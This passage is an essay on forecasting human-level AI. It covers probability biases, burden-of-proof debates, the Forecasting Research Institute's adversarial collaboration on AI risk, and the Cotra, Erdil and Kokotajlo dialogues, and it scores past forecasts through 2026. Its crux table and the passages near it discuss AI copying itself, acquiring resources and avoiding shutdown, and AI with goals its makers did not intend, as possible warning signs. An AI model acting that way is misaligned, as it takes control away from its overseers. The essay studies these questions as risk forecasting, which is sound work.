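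Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people leaned towards giving every listed possibility an equal probability. People who knew more about the subject did this less, but even leading experts in decision analysis did it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* replicated earlier experiments on this effect and found it in most of the scenarios, though it was weaker. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, reports that describing the components of a hypothesis in detail generally makes people think it more likely, while describing the alternatives in detail makes them think it less likely. A detailed scenario of AI takeoff and a detailed list of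 alternatives can therefore both be more persuasive than they should be.

### How heavy the burden is

Many people respond to forecasts of human-level AI with "that's too wild". Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, says this was his own first reaction, and he tries to turn it into a claim people can check. For example, when a founder says her startup will be the next Google, listeners can start with a low probability, because a huge number of startups never became that, and then ask what makes hers different.

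Karnofsky put the chance of AI that could automate nearly all the work of advancing science at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. How much evidence he needed depends on where he started:

- Davidson's central estimates were about 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060. Going from 8% to 10% takes evidence only 1.3 times as likely to turn up if such AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Going from 13% to 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely.
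- Karnofsky also claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Even after allowing for how early in history we may be living, he started from about 1 in 1,000. Reaching 15% from there takes evidence about 176 times as likely if the claim is true.

An AI that automates science could arrive this century even if this century isn't the most important one. Someone who rightly demands a lot of evidence for the claim that this century is the most important may demand just as much for the claim that such an AI will arrive in it.

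He considers two other reasons for doubt. The first is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. He accepts this as a reason to be skeptical of arrival by 2036, though growth over the whole of history has mostly accelerated. The second is the claim that experts have always said human-level AI was imminent. A review by his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, found this roughly true only from 1956 to 1973. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

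Failed warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem. As the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) explains, someone who is careful about an event with an unknown date will warn people early, be wrong several times, and lose their audience just before the event happens. This is a fair defence of people who say that AI could come at any time, but not of someone who has been saying "within ten years" for 30 years, because that forecast had a date and kept failing.

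Skeptics can also point out that no expert consensus supports an early date. Karnofsky agrees in *AI Timelines*, a later essay in the series, but says there is no consensus against one either, because no academic field studies the question. Answering it draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy. He thinks relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since building a technology and forecasting it are different skills.

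Karnofsky sympathizes with readers who find the discussion small and insular and would rather wait until hundreds of experts agree. But he thinks that could take too long, and that critics won't bother to refute an idea everyone ignores. These are good reasons to investigate the idea and prepare for it, but they don't make an early date more likely, so his probabilities have to rest on his other arguments.

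### From "we cannot know" to "it will not happen"

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) agreed with Kurzweil that nothing in physics rules out superintelligent machines or uploaded minds. He couldn't say what might make uploading a misguided goal, but he distrusted the "argument from absence of counterarguments". He trusted it less the further ahead a prediction was, because people are likely to learn something in the meantime that nobody has thought of. He asked whether any pre-1950 prediction about the 21st century doesn't now seem mostly quaint.

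This is a good reason to doubt a detailed picture of 2045, but a poor reason to expect human-level AI late, since surprises can also make a problem easier. Yet Aaronson said that if he were forced to guess, he would say it would take many more centuries or even millennia, though he allowed for unforeseeable events. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, noticed that Aaronson's two claims didn't fit together well. If distant goals usually change as people approach them, few will be reached by centuries of steady work, and Vassar could think of hardly any that had been.

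An absence of counterarguments is stronger evidence for a claim if qualified people have looked for them. Karnofsky's organisation paid outside experts to review most of its reports, and he became more confident when they found no fatal flaw. But he admitted that the best critics might consider the subject too silly to engage with.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander defines the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He mainly criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for reasoning this way about AI's dangers. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee AI's effects and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander says people also used the fallacy for years about AI timelines, arguing that because nobody knows when human-level AI will come, it won't come soon.

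Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and tests three against an imaginary alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth:

- *Disasters of this kind have never happened.* But nobody has a record of alien starships to consult. With AI, one person can count a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity, and another can count the early human species that died out after more intelligent ones appeared.
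- *Disaster is only one of a hundred possibilities.* But the number of possibilities depends on who writes the list. (This is the habit that Fox and Clemen measured.)
- *Nobody has proved that there is a danger.* But nobody has proved that there isn't one, so people still have to make their best guess.

Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This doesn't work for dates. If ignorance meant a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and also by 2060, there would be no chance of it arriving between those years. Complete ignorance doesn't produce a forecast. He is still right that anyone who says "not soon" has made an estimate and needs a reason for it.

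### What would surprise each side

Skeptics often ask proponents what observation would surprise them. One common answer is a human-level AI that fails to improve itself, which would count against the theory of an intelligence explosion. That observation would test the theory, but it would come too late to test a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Similarly, a prediction of human-level AI "this century" can't be proved wrong until 2100.

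A useful answer describes something that could happen soon. For example, a proponent who relies on METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 129 days, should expect it to grow about sevenfold in a year. If it only doubles, and the test tasks are long enough to measure it properly, the proponent should predict a later date.

Skeptics also have to support their position. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* argues that belief in a singularity within about a century is a matter of faith, because neither proof nor direct observation supports it. As evidence against such a singularity, the paper says that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in ordinary language. To the paper's credit, people can check this claim. But AI can now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so skeptics can no longer use it as evidence.

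Their standard is also too strict. Nobody can prove or directly observe that the next hundred years will pass without a singularity, so their standard would make that belief faith too. Most beliefs about the future rest on evidence that supports them to some degree without proving them.

Skeptics who think that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive could not be surprised by any arrival date, even next year. They can tell a proponent who predicts 2028 that the forecast is too confident, but not that it is too early.

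### Beliefs about how technology develops

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute is less about AI than about the history of technology. They distinguish transformationalists, who think AI will transform society, from skeptics. Within each camp, people differ in how much epistemic risk they tolerate, meaning the risk of being wrong when drawing conclusions beyond the evidence. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but get different results, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. Acemoglu, for instance, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

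They say everyone in the dispute has to take a position on three questions, none of which science can settle:

1. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could we recognize it?
2. How far back and how far ahead is it reasonable to look when predicting technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

Their history shows how much the second and third questions matter. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's best-known critic on this point, says that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will level off. But S-curves can mislead people too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it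 to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. He had presented the figure as a rough illustration, but it shows that people need as much justification for expecting a trend to flatten as for expecting it to continue.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof. They say that anyone who believes AGI is near must argue that nonbiological intelligence is possible, that long-run historical patterns will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This fairly describes what Kurzweil has to argue, but other proponents don't need all of these claims. Someone can expect human-level AI by 2040 while thinking that most technology is slowing down, because the forecast concerns one industry. Steady progress would also be enough if AI were already close to human level.

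People can also test more of the dispute than this account suggests. For example, whether AI can cope with unfamiliar problems had looked like a philosophical question, but Chollet's games partly measure it. The three questions probably explain why people start from different probabilities better than they explain why people still disagree after seeing the same results.

Forecasting AGI is complicated because a widely believed forecast can help make itself true. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, and the race may bring it sooner.

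### What motives can show

People on both sides explain their opponents' forecasts by their motives. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress that people in policy often dismiss talk of AGI as "a marketing ploy". Critics accuse Kurzweil of religious longing, and he has encouraged them by answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists. Skeptics face similar suspicion, since a researcher who has spent a career on a rival method has a reason to hope that language models will fail, and professors can lose standing by taking science fiction seriously.

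People's motives do affect how much their predictions should change your estimate. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and the head of an AI company says it will. If he would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate only to 54%. If someone with nothing to gain would say so 70% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the same statement should raise your estimate to 78%.

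Your estimate should not fall below 50% in either case. Showing that a source is unreliable removes a reason to expect AI early, but it doesn't add a reason to expect it late. Company heads' promises of early AI would be evidence for a late date only if they were more likely to make them when AI was actually far off.

Anthropic's staff may expect a lot from AI because they own shares in the company, but people who already expected a lot were also more likely to apply for a job there. Employees also don't always say what suits their employer. Ted Sanders was working at OpenAI when he and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%.

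Motives matter most when readers have to take someone's word. Anthropic's figures on how much its models help with research come from inside the company, so readers have good reason to ask what it gains from publishing them. Motives matter much less for Sanders's ten probabilities or Kurzweil's curves, because readers can see the steps and replace any number they doubt.

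## What happened when opponents worked through the disagreement

People might disagree about AI simply because they haven't spent enough time with the other side's arguments. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by paying 22 people to argue about AI for eight weeks. It used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

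The study was about the danger of AI rather than when it will arrive. Its main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning that people die out, or that the world's population or economy collapses almost entirely for at least a million years. In the study, "skeptics" are the people who thought this very unlikely. Most of them expected powerful AI this century, so "risk skeptics" is a clearer name.

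### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They found the 11 risk skeptics through a tournament the institute had run in 2022, where experts and superforecasters had argued about threats to humanity without persuading each other much. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

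Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarized that person's view and looked for cruxes with them. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion turned hostile. The risk skeptics read Karnofsky's essays and put questions to AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median risk skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

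The concerned group's median forecast of a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the risk skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The discussion caused only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Five risk skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

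Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists were similar. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the risk skeptics' account of the concerned view left out the concerned group's first argument, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The risk skeptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

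The study may understate what discussion can achieve. The risk skeptics had already argued for months in the 2022 tournament and still gave forecasts below 1%, so they were probably hard to persuade. Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of the participating scholars it surveyed reported updating their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

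### How to value a crux

The researchers wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030, well before anyone could know the answer to the main question. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's forecast. An alien invasion is a useless crux because nobody expects one, even though it might change everybody's mind about AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her forecast to 15.7% to be consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%.

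Her expected forecast in 2030 is the same as her forecast today, because she has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3, and these cancel out. If they didn't, she should change her forecast now. The question is informative because she expects to move by an average of about 5.6 points in one direction or the other (0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3).

The study used a logarithmic measure instead of percentage points, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%. The calculation has three steps:

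1. Measure Alice's uncertainty about a forecast p as H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 10, H(20%) is 0.2173.
2. Work out how uncertain she expects to be once she knows the answer: 0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%), or 0.2128.
3. Subtract. The question is worth 0.0045, about 2% of her original uncertainty.

Knowing for certain whether a catastrophe would happen would remove 100% of Alice's uncertainty. A value of 2% was similar to those of the concerned group's better questions, even though it sounds tiny.

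A second measure is whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people closer to agreement. Suppose Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. In 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and either way they will almost agree on the chance of a catastrophe.

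Nora and Sam, the two invented forecasters who disagreed only about whether current AI methods were enough, had a similar crux, but it was less useful because they had no date by which they would know the answer.

### The cruxes they found

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 of them into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and chose four for closer study. The table gives each group's median answers to five of the questions. Medians don't combine exactly, so the figures in a row may not add up as Alice's do.

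| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance it happens: concerned / risk skeptics | Concerned group's forecast of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Risk skeptics' forecast: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected researchers on AI alignment change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
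| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Explosive economic growth, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

The first row has the best question for bringing the groups together. If METR or a similar organisation finds these abilities, the median risk skeptic's forecast will rise tenfold, but only to 1%, and the risk skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

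The risk skeptics' forecasts were so low that the skeptics could not expect to change them much. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that if a single question could greatly reduce a disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception, since they are 39 points apart and one question would settle almost all of their disagreement. For that to happen, people must disagree sharply about what will happen in the near future but agree about what it would mean. The study's participants often met only the first condition. On the question about evidence of misalignment, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, the concerned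 group gave a 40% chance of a "yes" and the risk skeptics gave 1%. But a "yes" would raise the median risk skeptic's forecast only to 0.25%.

Each group also placed a lot of weight on whether people it trusted would change their minds. This may be sensible, because respected colleagues usually change their minds for a reason, but this crux doesn't show what that reason would be.

Some popular topics were almost worthless as cruxes. The median person in each group gave the same forecast whether or not American economic growth averaged more than 4% a year until 2030, and whether or not AI wrote academic articles and popular apps by itself.

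### What the study shows about timing

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The researchers defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median risk skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%.

This agreement may hide a large difference in dates. One person could expect powerful AI in 2035 and another in 2085, and both could give it a 90% chance by 2100. So the study shows that the disagreement about catastrophe can't come from one side thinking powerful AI is impossible, but it doesn't show that the groups had similar timelines.

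Neither group consistently expected more progress in the near term. The median risk skeptic gave a 70% chance to the question about AI coding and 20% to the one about AI solving new mathematical problems, both by 2030, compared with 65% and 10% in the concerned group. The skeptics expected less progress in robotics (5% against the concerned group's 20%) and in AI writing AI (2% against 10%).

The groups were much further apart about what would happen later. Explosive growth in the table means growth of more than 15% in one year. The concerned group thought this about 20 times as likely as the risk skeptics did. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the risk skeptics' was 2450.

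That 405-year gap reflects more than disagreement about how fast AI will improve. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked whether the question covered a world in which people defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. Someone who expects people to stay in charge of very capable AI could answer 2450 and still expect such AI in 2040.

The risk skeptics expected a long delay partly because they thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do great damage. They also thought that even an AI capable of most cognitive work would leave a long tail of tasks for people. The researchers say they still need to find out what explains the gap between the two dates.

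The disagreement about catastrophe is partly about timing. When asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the risk skeptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the risk skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the whole period.

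### The same date for AGI, decades apart on what follows

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 biological anchors forecast gave a median of about 2050, argues that this pattern is common. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that even people relatively unconcerned about catastrophe often now expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them expect a long delay before AGI transforms the world.

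To compare such views, she suggests asking how fast physical technology would improve once AI could do all the intellectual work of science. Her yardstick is the average pace of the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Suppose that this kind of AI arrives in mid-2028. She describes three views of what comes next:

- On the *fast* view, AI improves itself through better software and becomes vastly superhuman within months. It then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.
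- On the *slow* view, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical side of AI, such as the production of chips. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- On the third view, there is *no takeoff*. AI makes research modestly faster, or only stops it from slowing down.

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still expect different rates of progress afterwards. In a made-up example, three people give the same date for AGI. The first expects technology to then advance by 100 years' worth each year, which would complete a century of progress at the old pace by mid-2029. The second expects ten years' worth each year, which would take until 2038. The third expects one and a half years' worth, which would take until 2095, 66 years later than the first person expects.

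Cotra adds that people often weaken the definition of AGI, especially if they expect it within a year or two. This makes the delay they expect afterwards look longer than it would under a stricter definition. She also notes that someone who expects slow progress after AGI will probably expect AGI itself to arrive later, so it is somewhat artificial to compare views while holding the arrival date fixed.

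Her suspicion about what unconcerned people believe doesn't come from a survey, but the institute's study gives it some support. The study's risk skeptics also expected powerful AI long before AI displaced humans. However, most of them were superforecasters chosen for their low forecasts of extinction, so their answers don't establish how common that combination of views is.

### Three forecasters in 2023

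In November 2023 Cotra took part in a written dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. All three forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Erdil later said on an Epoch AI podcast that his, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines were separated by factors of about three. By that measure, Cotra was midway between the other two. In years, she was much closer to Kokotajlo, with a forecast nine years from his and 27 from Erdil's.

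The ratio is a natural measure if people agree about how much work remains but disagree about how fast it will go, since someone who expects progress to be a third as fast will expect to wait three times as long. It is less useful if they disagree about what work remains, such as when one person thinks AI needs two more breakthroughs and another doesn't.

### What the 2027 and "normal technology" camps conceded

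Two widely read 2025 publications had a larger disagreement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. "AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated the two views in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025).

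Later that year, members of both teams published a joint statement about what they agreed on. It used the term "strong AGI" for AI far more general and capable than anything then available. The *AI 2027* side accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI might not arrive before 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Both sides expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon and to matter at least as much as the internet.

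These concessions were real, but neither side had to change its views much to make them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues already had median forecasts later than 2027 and gave substantial probability to the 2030s and beyond. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree about what strong AGI would do without thinking it any more likely. The statement mainly showed that high benchmark scores in the next few years would not settle the argument, since both sides predicted them.

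### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Three years after the written dialogue, Erdil and Kokotajlo met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil was by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that the two agreed about much more than he had expected.

They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel's summary gives Erdil's probability as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly longer period.

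Erdil said they differed mainly over the research feedback loop. He described the idea that, even with computing power and real data roughly fixed, the loop could produce many tenfold improvements before fizzling out, perhaps yielding ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to call that likely.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then more likely than not accelerate a lot.

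A result that requires two steps can have less than a 50% chance even if each step is more likely than not. If each step has a 60% chance, the chance of both is 36%. If the two chances are equal, each must be above about 71% for the chance of both to exceed 50%. Kokotajlo's figure allows until the end of 2028 for the automation, so he may well have given the first step that much. But someone could agree with both of his statements, put 60% on each, and end up closer to Erdil's 20% than to a confident prediction.

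According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slow down. Erdil said he and Christiano also differed mainly over the feedback loop.

Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo didn't consider the difference between their probabilities huge. Both thought even the lower one justified making a serious plan. That is reasonable for preparations that take years and are useful in either case. The difference matters more when deciding whether to make large sacrifices now, such as pausing AI development, which Erdil thought was premature.

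### Which differences shrank

Erdil's forecasts changed considerably between the two conversations. In 2023 his median was about 2063. When he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, it was 2045 or later, and Patel wrote that Erdil didn't consider an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, and he gave an intelligence explosion up to a 20% chance.

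Kokotajlo's initial median was about 2027. In 2026 he put more than 50% on AI surpassing human experts by the end of 2028. By then the gap between his forecast and Erdil's had shrunk from about 36 years to roughly 12, though the comparison is loose because the forecasts are about different events. The change is much smaller as a ratio. Erdil's median was ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's in 2023 and about seven times as far away in 2026.

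AI also improved enormously between the two conversations, so argument alone doesn't explain the convergence. Participants in the institute's study also often attributed their updates to events in the world. Discussion seems to have been better at showing where people disagreed than at changing their minds. The joint statement removed benchmark scores from the dispute, and Erdil and Kokotajlo traced most of their disagreement to one feedback loop.

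The disagreement about what happens after AI can do most intellectual work has been much harder to resolve. It divided the two groups in the institute's study, and it also divided Erdil from Kokotajlo and the joint statement's writers from one another. For those who expect AI to help finish the research, it also affects their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

The study's participants also kept different starting points. The risk skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to other species. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, and the risk skeptics usually wanted a demonstration.

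One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this second difference might come from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs theory to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough.

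The second commenter is right that failing to persuade skilled forecasters counts against an argument. How much it counts depends on whether their skill carries over to the study's questions. Most of the evidence for that skill comes from questions about world politics that were settled within two years, whereas the study asked about the next 77 years.

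## How the forecasts have scored so far

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Life magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. Both deadlines passed without such a machine. The website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both claims.

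A missed deadline shows that a forecaster was too early, but not by how much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Because the event they predicted did eventually happen, their error is a reason to distrust confident dates but not to think that an overdue event is impossible.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. That distance is suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will check. But most of the predictions fell outside that range.

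Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates were much like non-experts'. AI Impacts later re-examined the data and traced this claim to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. The claim seems to have persisted. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites a 2012 study, apparently Armstrong and Sotala's, as evidence that experts predict AI no more accurately than the public.

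Researchers have done better on nearer events. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 of them about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts "just right" overall, though some dates were too late and others too early. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but it was doing so in 2022. They also expected it to fold laundry and beat people at the video game Angry Birds within about six years, and it had done neither when Asterisk checked.

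### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks and too low on the fifth, which tests cybersecurity. But AI companies' revenue was almost double what they expected, and they greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

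Todd reviews a different set of forecasts, made mostly by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He concludes that almost everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

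| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion |
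| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the institute's panel | Time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
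| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem by about 2054 (median) | Computer-checked proof in November 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists within five years | Number of radiologists grew |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |

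"Almost everyone" looks too strong given the first rows. The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They were an unusual group. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's own newsletter and posts, and people who follow AI that closely tend to expect more of it.

Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the respondents' forecast for the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he often guessed a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. Second, he misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain near the bottom can come just before a very large one.

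People who extend trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

A more controlled comparison, reported by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, had a less dramatic outcome. It matched ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals also beat every individual AI system. The trend forecast therefore looks roughly right on timing, though AI systems seem level with the best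 human forecasters rather than ahead of them.

### The mathematics surprise

The largest error in the table concerns mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem to be solved about 12 years after the date they gave for AI that does every task better than people. This order was reasonable, since no person had solved six of the Millennium Prize problems.

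Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, traces how quickly the results grew. In January 2026 AI was solving minor problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of which turned out to have published solutions already. In July a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, in three or more dimensions. A computer check confirmed it within a day. The claims of that autumn were bigger, and their standing differs:

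- *Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September).* The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI announced a solution in which they don't. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it. The proof has a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, but mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit and whether the formal statement matches the original one.
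- *OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October).* About half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.
- *The Riemann hypothesis (November).* Alpöge released a proof of this claim about the distribution of prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.
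- *Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November).* Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that smooth flow can break down here too. When Liu wrote, nobody had checked it independently, and the pair had not released its numerical part.

Todd wrote in October, when the best candidate for a solved Millennium problem was OpenAI's September result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains why it was debatable whether that result counted. The official problem has several versions, and OpenAI solved the ones with an outside force, which aren't what most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem". The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", while OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

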